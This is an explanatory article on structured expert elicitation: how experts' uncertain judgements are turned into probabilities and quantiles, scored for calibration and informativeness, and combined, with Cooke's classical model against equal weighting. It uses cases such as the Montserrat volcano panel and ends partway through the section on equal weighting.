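# Quantifying expert judgement to reduce uncertainty and bias

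## What experts are asked for and how their answers are scored

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs as numbers. Regulators, engineers and health agencies use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody has measured or that nobody can measure in time, such as the chance that an old dam fails or the dose at which a new chemical harms people. The experts who answer in one study are its panel. They usually give probabilities or ranges, which an analyst can merge into a single answer, feed into a model of the decision, and score once the true values are known. Practitioners agree on much about how to ask the questions, but they disagree about what to do with the answers.

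In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer and policy scholar Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to needed research, and recommends it for decisions that must be made before scientists can finish that research.

### A decision that could not wait

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat became active after 400 years of quiet. The volcano took up a third of the island, where about 12,000 people lived. The authorities had to decide whether to issue warnings, restrict travel or move people out, and the volcanologists there disagreed about what would happen next. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes earlier examples of both possible mistakes in the region. On Martinique in 1902, officials put politics ahead of public concern, and an eruption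 killed as many as 29,000 people. On Guadeloupe in 1976, officials evacuated a large population for several months while scientists quarrelled in public, but the eruption never came.

If a scientist had told Montserrat's authorities that "the risk is low", the statement would have been ambiguous. "Low" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. The risk could be of an explosion, a collapse of the lava dome or a death in a particular village, over the next week or the next year. The scientist might also have assumed that the people nearest the crater had already left.

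Experts disagree about what probability words mean. Morgan reports that members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on words that the agency was considering for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that a member would still call "likely" varied across the committee by four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. The highest probability that a member would call "not likely" varied by more than five orders of magnitude, and the ranges for the two terms overlapped.

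The choice between words and numbers can also change what people do. Doyle, McClure and colleagues gave participants an eruption forecast and asked whether they would evacuate a hypothetical town. Fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast used words than when it used the equivalent numbers. With numbers, though, many participants misjudged how a probability relates to the period it covers. Still, when *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested 1,202 people on a scheme that assigns numerical bounds to probability words, readers followed the scheme more closely with numbers, with or without words, than with words alone.

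Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010) describes how a group of volcanologists gave the authorities on Montserrat guidance within two hours, including the percentage chance of a violent explosion. The island's scientific advisers later expressed the danger as the chance that the volcano would kill a person in a given zone in the next year, for example 1 in 1,000. Officials can compare such a figure with the risk from a hurricane or a dangerous job.

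Giving numbers instead of words matters most when probabilities are small. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most people would call both risks low, even though the second is five times the first.

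### Probabilities, quantiles and clear questions

The probability a volcanologist gives is subjective, because no one can repeat the events of 1995 on Montserrat many times and count the explosions. It expresses how strongly the volcanologist believes something, given all the evidence he or she has. It is not arbitrary, though. Morgan points out that such probabilities must obey the ordinary laws of probability, and that they should converge on the observed frequency where there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events.

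The strength of a person's belief can be measured from their choices. *The anatomy of the squizzel* (Cooke, 2004) explains a definition by the statistician Leonard Savage that uses lottery tickets. One ticket pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $100 otherwise. Another pays the same if the United States wins. If John may have only one and takes the French ticket, he believes in a French win at least as strongly as in an American one. His belief can be given a number by comparing the French ticket with a ticket on a known chance, such as drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If he finds the two tickets equally attractive when 15 of the balls are red, his probability for a French win is 15%. Savage proved that if a person's choices meet a few conditions, exactly one set of probabilities underlies them. One condition is that anyone who prefers the French ticket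 to the American one, and the American to the Belgian, also prefers the French to the Belgian. People sometimes violate these conditions, which describe how a rational person would choose.

A question has a clear operational meaning when everybody can agree on which observation would settle it. Cooke's title comes from a question that lacked one. In 1996 he asked a colleague how many legs a squizzel has, and the colleague asked what a squizzel was, which Cooke considered the right answer. "Will the region become less stable?" also lacks a clear operational meaning. A forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence used a question that has one: "Will the Turkish government release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013?" The question behind the epidemic figures, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and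 the efficacy of safeguards*, specifies a cause, a minimum of 100,000 deaths and a year, 2028.

Analysts must specify the conditions in a question as carefully as the event. A typical Montserrat question in *Expert Elicitation Case Histories* (Aspinall, 2013) begins with "given current conditions" and covers the next year. Analysts must also say whether they want the probability of one event or a frequency. "Will it rain tomorrow?" concerns one event. The share of 20-degree days on which it rains is a frequency that somebody could count, and an expert can be quite sure of it while remaining unsure about tomorrow.

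Many decisions depend on unknown amounts, such as how far a flow of hot ash will travel or how long a repair will take. For these, experts usually give quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the true answer will fall at or below with a stated probability. Analysts typically ask for the 50% quantile, which is the median, and the 5% and 95% quantiles, which enclose a 90% range.

Morgan illustrates the questioning with a colleague who often drives to the airport. They first agree to consider the drive alone, in normal traffic, with no major accidents and no ice storm. The colleague puts the longest plausible time at 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Later questions provide points between the extremes, and a few are enough to draw the distribution. The colleague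 gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes, so 60 is the 98% quantile, and 0.65 that it takes more than 40, so 40 is the 35% quantile.

### Target questions and seed questions

The target question is the unknown on which the decision depends. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as a good example, because it is measurable in principle but not in practice. The speed of light is a poor target because physicists can measure it, and so is the behaviour of a god, because no science has measurements of it. Morgan adds that people may know a great deal about a subject and still be unable to predict it, and he doubts their predictions more when the outcome depends more on how individuals and societies behave.

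Analysts can rarely check experts' answers to target questions, so they also ask seed questions, which some papers call calibration questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the analyst already has the answers or will have them soon, while the experts do not have them to hand. On Montserrat, the analysts had to write some seed questions in a hurry. They asked what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide were caused by pyroclastic flows, the fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that threatened the island. They also asked about the published cost of a well-known evacuation. Both questions tested judgement about volcanic hazards more than book learning. A question about the population of Venice would be unsuitable, because the decision-maker does not need experts who are good at general knowledge.

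Much of the disagreement in this field is about the assumption that experts who answer seed questions well will also answer target questions well.

### Bias and noise

Suppose ten experts estimate the same quantity. If most of their estimates are too high, the panel has a bias, an error in a consistent direction that a group shares or one person repeats. Any scatter among their estimates is noise. A single expert can also be noisy, and may give 10% on Monday and 20% on Thursday from the same evidence. Some noise is avoidable. Aspinall warns that when the analyst leaves the background conditions vague, each expert assumes different ones, so their answers scatter for reasons unrelated to the volcano they are assessing.

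The distinction matters because averaging works on only one of the two. Let b be the bias that all the experts share, and let each expert's noise be independent with variance σ². The average of n experts then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If experts share a bias of 10 points and each has independent noise of 20 points, one expert's expected squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. Averaging the answers of ten experts reduces it to 140, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 104. Adding more experts cannot reduce it below 100, the square of the shared bias.

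Psychologists have catalogued many sources of error, and four of them come up constantly in elicitation.

Overconfidence means giving ranges that are too narrow, or probabilities that are too extreme, for what one knows. Morgan summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, in which only 2% of the true answers should have fallen outside the stated ranges, and finds overconfidence throughout. Physicists have been overconfident too. For more than two decades, the error bars around the recommended value for the speed of light excluded today's best value.

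Anchoring is the habit of starting from the first number that comes up and adjusting it too little. Morgan therefore asked about the longest and shortest drive first and would leave the best estimate until last.

Groupthink happens when people in a discussion drift towards agreement and keep their doubts to themselves. *Uncertainty quantification with experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) compares established procedures, all of which have experts write down their first estimates in private to guard against groupthink.

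A motivated answer serves some purpose other than accuracy. In the article that Resources for the Future excerpts, Aspinall mentions the chief scientist who must give advice during an emergency while under pressure to be extremely cautious. Such an adviser has a reason to give a higher number than he or she believes.

### Scoring a range

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated expert gives a 70% probability will happen. Similarly, about 90% of the expert's 90% ranges should contain the true answer.

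Small samples make the test less simple than it sounds. Take an expert who gives 90% ranges for ten unrelated seed questions. If the ranges are sound, each has a 10% chance of missing, and the probability of exactly k misses is

C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of ten. That gives 35% for no misses, 39% for one, 19% for two and 6% for three. Four or more misses would occur only about 1.3% of the time. An analyst who sees four can suspect bad luck, but overconfidence is the better guess. Three misses are much weaker evidence, because three or more would turn up 7% of the time with sound ranges. Colson and Cooke work through the same example, and the classical model, Cooke's method of weighting experts, uses a probability of this kind as a score.

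Missing three or fewer of ten questions is weaker evidence of good calibration than people tend to assume. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time is seriously overconfident, yet the same formula, with 0.3 in place of 0.1, gives this expert a 65% chance of three misses or fewer. A ten-question test will identify very poor judges, but mediocre ones will often pass.

Calibration alone is also easy to fake. An expert could answer nine questions with a range from zero to a trillion and the tenth with a range that cannot contain the answer. These 90% ranges would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody would learn anything from them. Calibration doesn't measure informativeness, which is how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat background distribution. Colson and Cooke give the example of experts estimating what share of a population has been exposed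 to a hazard. A 90% range from 0.05 to 0.10 is far more useful to a health official than one from 0.03 to 0.90, provided the expert's ranges can be trusted. Overconfident experts are informative but poorly calibrated, because their narrow ranges keep missing the answer.

In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested whether people who give narrower intervals are also more accurate or better calibrated. They used data from the US intelligence tournament, where participants gave a best estimate for each event and an interval around it. Among the 53 participants who had answered at least 20 questions, no correlation between interval width and accuracy or calibration was significant at the 5% level. These data therefore don't support simply trusting whoever seems most certain, although a sample of 53 may be too small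 to detect a modest relationship, and the participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the usual measure for events that either happen or do not. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some papers, including the one by Hanea and colleagues, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2. Halving these scores converts them to the 0 to 1 scale.

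The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If it rains on 60 of 200 days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster gives 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, which is better because lower scores are better on this measure. The second score is lower because the forecasts separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it is not.

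The score has another property that matters when experts know they are being tested. Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The score that the expert expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q, so experts expect the best score when they report their true belief. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, or strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. An expert who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

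Many natural-looking scoring rules fail to reward honesty. If the analyst used the plain difference between the probability and the outcome instead of its square, the same expert would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 for falsely reporting 100%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration. Even a proper rule encourages honesty only among experts who want a good expected score. An expert who wants to finish first in a contest may gamble on extreme numbers, and one who fears blame for a missed eruption may care little about the score.

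Scores also need a baseline for comparison. A Brier skill score is positive when a forecaster's Brier score is better than that of a baseline forecast. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, checked 110 of the probabilities that the Montserrat panel had given for future hazards. Of the 75 that bore on people's lives, 83% had a positive skill score. It is rare in this field for a real panel to be scored on the questions it was convened to answer. However, the baseline was an "uninformed" forecast, which can be easy to beat. If the baseline is even odds, any forecast on the right side of 50% gets a positive skill score.

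### Where structured methods came from

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed Delphi, one of the first formal methods. It collects experts' opinions through repeated questionnaires. Aspinall notes that in its early form, experts gave single best guesses, which don't show the decision-maker how uncertain the experts are.

For its 1975 study of reactor accidents, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had obtained its experts' judgements and opened the process to scientific review. Colson and Cooke regard this as the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement. It also revealed that the experts differed widely and that nobody had a principled way to decide whom to believe or how to combine their judgements.

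Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, proposed testing the experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) date the approach to publications between 1987 and 1991, and say that one of its distinguishing features is that it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which data can support or undermine. The European Space Agency used an early version. By 2004 the Delft group and its collaborators had questioned 29 panels on subjects from cranes and rocket propulsion to groundwater. By then, Montserrat had also become the first volcanic emergency in which scientists used a formal procedure of this kind.

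People in the field now speak of structured expert judgement. By the definition of Hanea and colleagues, a structured procedure

1. asks questions that have clear operational meanings;
2. follows transparent rules, so that others can trace, repeat and review the work;
3. anticipates the most important psychological and motivational biases and takes steps to reduce them;
4. documents everything thoroughly;
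5. provides opportunities to check the answers against reality.

In their 2021 review, Hanea and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition and that this list may be somewhat restrictive. Practitioners most often skip the fifth item. Analysts consult experts when the true answer is unavailable, good seed questions take time to write, and, as Colson and Cooke complain, committees and pundits commonly ask to be trusted because of their credentials.

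There are five main views about what to do once a panel has answered. Cooke and his followers weight the experts by their scores on seed questions. Their critics count every expert equally because they think lasting differences in skill are too hard to measure. A third group has the experts compare their reasons and revise their numbers before settling on an answer. Some statisticians prefer a better formula for combining the answers, one that accounts for what the experts know in common and what each knows alone. Morgan, among others, would show the decision-maker the full spread of opinion rather than reduce it to a single probability.

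## The case for weighting experts by tested accuracy

Cooke's weights are based on treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which the seed questions test. An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for many quantities is claiming that about 5% of the true values will fall below the 5% quantiles, 45% between the 5% and 50% quantiles, and so on.

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, defend weighting experts by test results on the grounds that a panel should seek "rational consensus", rather than take a census of opinion in a field or give each interest group an equal say. Under rational consensus, the experts and the client agree on a method before anyone knows what answer it will produce, and they accept the result as the group's answer even if no member personally believes it. The method has to meet four conditions. Reviewers must be able to reproduce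 the result, the analyst must check the experts' numbers against reality, the scoring must encourage experts to state their true opinions, and nobody may prejudge an expert. Anyone who rejects the result afterwards must name a further condition that the method violated. Cooke's own weighting scheme is called the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. He and Goossens acknowledge that other schemes could meet the same conditions as well or better.

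### Scoring the hypothesis

The expert gives the three quantiles for every seed and target question. They divide the possible values of each quantity into four intervals, with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst then counts how many of the N true seed values fell into each interval and divides the counts by N, which gives the observed shares s₁ to s₄. The relative information measures how far the shares are from the probabilities:

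I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. I is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

Luck alone produces some mismatch, and more when there are few questions, so the analyst multiplies I by 2N. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large.

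Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions, and the true values fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Then I = 0.044, 2N × I = 0.89, and the p-value is about 0.83. This is the highest possible score on ten questions, because the ideal count for each outer interval is 0.5, which no actual count can equal. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. Expert B's counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3, so seven of the ten true values lie outside the 90% ranges. This gives I = 1.057, 2N × I = 21.1, and a p-value of about 0.0001.

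Real experts often resemble B more than A. Hanea and Nane collected the scores of 322 experts from studies done before 2006 and found that 73% were below 0.05, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis. Only 6.7% of 222 pools of experts, drawn from 74 studies, scored below 0.05. But a third of those pools weighted experts equally, so the figures support combining experts at least as much as they support testing them.

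### Scoring informativeness

The classical model scores informativeness as well as accuracy. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% on each side. The background distribution is flat over this interval. When the answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, it is flat on a logarithmic scale instead. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals and compares the result with the background:

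Inf = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background that lie in the expert's four intervals. An expert's overall score is the average over the questions.

Hanea and Nane give examples for percentages, using a background range from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. The score depends on how the probability is spread within the 90% range as well as on the range's width. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score almost the same as 15, 17 and 75, although the second range is three times as wide, because the second set puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

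An expert's informativeness score depends on the whole panel, because one colleague with extreme answers widens the background range and makes everyone else look more informative. The score does not measure accuracy. Experts can raise it as much as they like by moving their quantiles closer together, so Cooke does not let it dominate the weighting.

### From scores to weights

An expert's combined score is the product of the two:

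weight before rescaling = statistical accuracy × informativeness, or zero if statistical accuracy is below the cut-off.

The analyst rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions for each target question. The result is called an opinion pool, a single distribution that a formula produces from several. Cooke calls it the "decision maker", although it is a virtual expert whose opinion the actual decision-maker may adopt.

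Statistical accuracy affects the product far more than informativeness does. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) reports that informativeness within a panel typically varies by a factor of less than three, while accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude. Cooke designed the weighting this way so that narrow ranges cannot make up for wrong ones. Even if expert B were three times as informative as expert A, B would get less than 0.04% of the weight.

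The theory behind the scores requires a cut-off above zero but does not determine its value. The statistician Simon French suggested trying each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off in turn. For each one, the analyst builds the resulting pool and scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest combined score. This cut-off is usually so high that only one or two experts receive any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight.

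Aspinall prefers a cut-off low enough to include every expert. In his *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke calls this "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy" but says it has worked well in practice. Another option is to keep every expert who scores above a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01.

Clients tend to object to giving a respected scientist zero weight. Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to reply that zero weight does not mean zero value, because other experts have already contributed what this one knows. That explanation fits an expert who duplicates a better colleague, but it fits less well for one who failed the test or simply came second. Zero-weight experts do still affect the result, since their quantiles help set the background range. When Hanea and Nane removed one such expert from a panel on melting ice sheets, the accuracy of the pool fell from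 0.7 to 0.3.

The weights so far are global, so each expert has the same weight on every question. With item-specific weights, the analyst multiplies accuracy by the expert's informativeness on each question. Experts who recognise that they know little about a question can then reduce their own influence on it by giving a wide range. In the 74 studies that Hanea and Nane rescored, item-specific weights gave a more informative pool than global weights in 57% of cases, a more accurate one in 21% and a higher combined score in 41%. Analysts generally use global weights unless item-specific ones do markedly better.

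Cooke and Goossens had a computer search real data for the weights that gave the best pool, and found that these weights bore little relation to how well each expert had done. In a study of Dutch office rents, the best pool combined the most accurate portfolio manager, who scored 0.33, with a colleague who scored 0.02. It left out a third manager who scored 0.15, and no one could have justified that omission to the manager concerned. Choosing weights this way would also tempt experts to skew their answers towards a result they wanted.

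### How much one answer matters

With ten seed questions, a single answer can change the weights considerably. In the table, expert C starts with the same counts as A, and in each row one more true value falls in an outer interval instead of a middle one. The last column gives C's share of the weight in a panel of two, assuming both experts are equally informative and the cut-off excludes neither.

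| True values in C's four intervals | Outside C's 90% ranges | C's statistical accuracy | C's weight beside A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 5 | 0.014 | 2% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.0018 | 0.2% |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The bottom rows are easy to defend, because sound 90% ranges almost never miss six or seven times out of ten. The top rows are harder to defend, because one extra miss nearly halves C's weight and two cut it to 11%, yet 7% of perfectly calibrated experts miss three or more times. Luck also decides who gets the top score, since a perfectly calibrated expert has only a 2.6% chance of the counts that earn it, 1, 4, 4 and 1.

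An expert's medians also affect the score. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts with identical 90% ranges on ten questions. One has the counts 1, 4, 4, 1 and scores 0.83. The other differs only in four medians, which equal the true values. The scoring rule assigns a true value that equals the median to the interval below it, so this expert's counts become 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score drops to 0.39. In a panel of these two, the expert with the four exact medians would get about a third of the weight.

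Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that nobody should read much into such differences. They add that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions. Cooke agrees that ten questions can identify only gross differences, but says panels usually contain them. However, the weights are proportional to the score, so an expert who scores 0.83 gets about twice the weight of one who scores 0.39, whether or not the difference is meaningful.

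Weighting by tested accuracy can give one expert all the weight, as it did in a panel on the threat that Asian carp pose to Lake Erie. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports that 11 experts answered seed questions on topics such as the mass of walleye in the lake and the diet of yellow perch. Their accuracy ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76, and the expert with 0.76 received all the weight. Another expert had an accuracy of 0.53 but gave much more informative answers, and so had the higher combined score, 0.68 against 0.65. This expert received no weight because the cut-off is based on accuracy alone. The outcome was at least stable, since the same expert kept all the weight whichever seed question the analysts removed.

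The office-rent study was less stable. For 8 of its 16 seed questions, removing just that one question changed the pool about as much as the experts differed from one another. Each time, the manager who had scored 0.15 fell below the one who had scored 0.02, which made a different pool possible. Cooke says that removing one of ten seed questions commonly changes a pool's accuracy by a factor of two or three.

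Ties can also cause trouble. On a defence panel with 13 seed questions, three experts shared the highest possible accuracy, 0.928. The cut-off could not separate them, and the pool of all three did worse than any one of them alone. If every expert on a panel is very poor, the method may give all the weight to the least poor one. Hanea and Nane think equal weighting is a much better choice in that case.

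Analysts can reduce this sensitivity by asking more seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel with a full day and no more than 35 target questions. But steadier weights do not necessarily predict any better on new questions.

### Does the scheme reward honesty?

The decision analyst Robert Clemen (2008) asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether the weights give experts a positive incentive to report their beliefs honestly on each question. They do not, because statistical accuracy uses only the four totals. An expert can distort individual answers without lowering it, as long as the distortions balance.

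Suppose an expert is nearly sure that each of ten percentages lies between 40 and 60, but deliberately reports medians outside that range. On five questions the expert gives 38, 62 and 63 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so the truth almost certainly falls in the second of the four intervals. On the other five the expert gives 37, 38 and 62, so it almost certainly falls in the third. The counts are then 0, 5, 5 and 0, and the accuracy score is 0.55. A perfectly calibrated expert who answers honestly can expect only about 0.44, because the counts vary by chance. The false answers even look more informative than honest ones, since each puts 45% of the probability within a single percentage point.

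An expert who tried this would also distort the target answers unless they could recognise the seed questions. The pattern would also be easy to spot, because studies that follow Cooke's rules publish the individual answers. Still, the example shows that, unlike the Brier score, this score does not reward honesty on each question.

Cooke makes the weaker claim that his score rewards honesty about average probabilities over a long series of questions. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016) proves this. Suppose an expert believes that each true value will fall into the four intervals with probabilities q, independently of the others. The expert then expects the observed shares to settle at q as the number of questions grows. If the expert chose quantiles that make q equal to the required p, 2N × I keeps roughly the same chi-square distribution however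 large N becomes, and the expected score stays close to one half. If q differs from p, I settles at some positive number, 2N × I grows without limit, and the score falls to zero. Higher informativeness cannot offset this fall, because the proof assumes that informativeness stays within fixed bounds. Statisticians call such a score asymptotically strictly proper.

The theorem describes the long run, which can require far more than the 10 to 20 seed questions that panels usually answer. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, then on 20 questions typically 3 true values would fall below the range, 7 between its lower end and the expert's median, 7 between the median and the upper end, and 3 above the range. These counts give a respectable score of 0.10, enough to earn some weight on many panels. The same proportions on 100 questions would give a score of about one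 in a million.

### Questions that go wrong together

Both the p-value and the proof assume that the seed questions are independent. Cooke defends this assumption as something the decision-maker wants from an expert. If the first few true values all fell outside an expert's ranges and the expert then wanted to widen the rest, the expert would be learning from the test, and the decision-maker needs experts who do not have to learn from it.

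However, even an ideal expert can miss several questions at once if the answers share a cause. An economist might give sound ranges for inflation in ten neighbouring countries, but a jump in energy prices could then push most of the true values above the 95% quantiles. The score would treat these misses as separate errors, even though one surprise caused them all.

In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated expert scoring with related questions and found that a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. Adding more questions of the same kind does not solve the problem. Calleo calculated that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set carries no more information than about 15 independent questions, however large it is. In three real studies,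 on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil markets and growth, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Related seed questions distort the weights less than the scores, because a shared surprise lowers every expert's accuracy and the weights depend on how the experts compare. Calleo rescored 45 published studies as if related questions had reduced the effective number of seed questions by a fifth to a half. More than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies. The correction is simple to apply, because the standard software already has a setting that matches its basic version. Estimating how strongly the questions are related is harder, and Calleo found that conclusions about individual experts depended on the assumptions behind that estimate.

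### Accuracy or informativeness?

Cooke objects to weighting experts by their total Brier scores. The Brier score is a proper score, so it rewards honesty on every question, but Cooke argues that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. The Brier score is 0.25 on every toss, whichever way the coin lands, so the expert gets the same total for 50 heads as for 100 heads in a row, even though 100 heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence against the expert's probabilities. The classical model would distinguish the two cases because it compares the whole set of outcomes with the whole set of forecasts.

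Still, the Brier score would reveal a difference once there was a rival forecaster to compare. A forecaster who had given a 90% chance of heads on each toss would score 0.01 after 100 heads. The Brier score is good for comparing forecasters but poor for testing one alone, whereas Cooke starts by treating each expert as a hypothesis to be tested alone.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, compare two forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. Ann is perfectly calibrated: it rains on 5 of her 5% days, 15 of her 15% days and so on. Bob is badly calibrated. It rains on 1 day in 100 at each of his levels below 50%, and on 99 in 100 at each level above. Bob still has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, and he also wins on the logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule.

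Nane and Cooke take this as proof that such scores can favour the wrong expert. Whether Bob is the wrong expert depends on the decision. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% would be right on 990 days with Bob and on 750 with Ann. Someone who calls off an outdoor event at a 10% risk would do badly with Bob, because he forecasts between 15% and 45% on 400 days when the real risk is 1%. Decisions about dams and volcanoes are usually like the second example, because they depend on small probabilities that officials accept as stated.

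The same dispute arises over ranges. Some researchers scored forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic with the interval score, which adds the width of a range to a penalty that grows with how far the range misses the true value. Lower scores are better. In his *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2022), Cooke considers a quantity that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An honest 90% range from 0.05 to 0.95 has an expected score of 0.95, but a 2% range from 0.49 to 0.51 scores better, at 0.51. The example is much weaker if everyone has to give 90% ranges, as Cooke partly concedes. An expert who then gave a 90% range containing only 0.5 would have an expected score of 5.

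Cooke's example against the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does not have this weakness. The CRPS scores a whole distribution by how far its probability lies from the true value. For the same quantity between 0 and 1, Cooke compares an expert who spreads all the probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 with one who spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. They have the same expected score, about 0.2, although the first rules out 30% of the possible outcomes and the second 60%. The second expert's distribution is narrower and better centred, which makes up for the extra overconfidence. A planner whose losses grow with the size of the error might accept that trade-off, but a safety regulator who needs to know what could happen probably would not.

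The classical model has the opposite weakness, because it does not measure how far an answer is from the truth. In the office-rent study, the equally weighted pool scored poorly on accuracy because only 4 of the 16 true values lay above its medians. Yet its medians were slightly closer to the truth than the performance-weighted pool's. Cooke says his group once tried weighting experts by the distance between their medians and the truth. The resulting pool had better medians but scored lower on statistical accuracy and informativeness.

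Cooke's choice of score is therefore a decision about which errors matter most, as he acknowledges. He and Nane compare designing a scoring method to designing a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but does not follow from them, so other designs may work too. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compares five possible measures, including the chi-square test and the CRPS, on 6,864 estimates from 49 classical-model studies, and reports that they behave differently. Nane and Cooke adapted the CRPS so that it no longer depended on units of measurement, then used it to combine experts from the same 49 studies. The results were competitive with the classical model's on both statistical accuracy and average percentage error.

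## The case for counting all experts equally

Critics of Cooke's method accept that some experts are better than others, but doubt that ten or twenty seed questions can reveal which ones. They also worry that wrong weights do more damage than equal ones. Equal weighting gives each of n experts a weight of 1/n, so the analyst needs no seed questions or cut-off, and no expert gets zero weight. Outsiders can check the result with a calculator. Even *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which argues against equal weighting, calls it natural to believe that experts who have been vetted and appointed to a panel should be weighted equally.

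Equal weights are not entirely neutral, because whoever picks the panel determines how much weight each school of thought gets. If seven of ten experts belong to one school, that school gets 70% of the total weight.

### Why estimated weights can do harm

Suppose two experts estimate the same quantities, and their errors are independent and centred on zero. A's errors have a variance of 1 and B's a variance of 1.5, so A is the better judge. If A has weight w, the error variance of their weighted average is

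w² + 1.5(1 − w)².

The best choice is w = 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% higher, so ignoring a real difference in skill increases the variance very little here.

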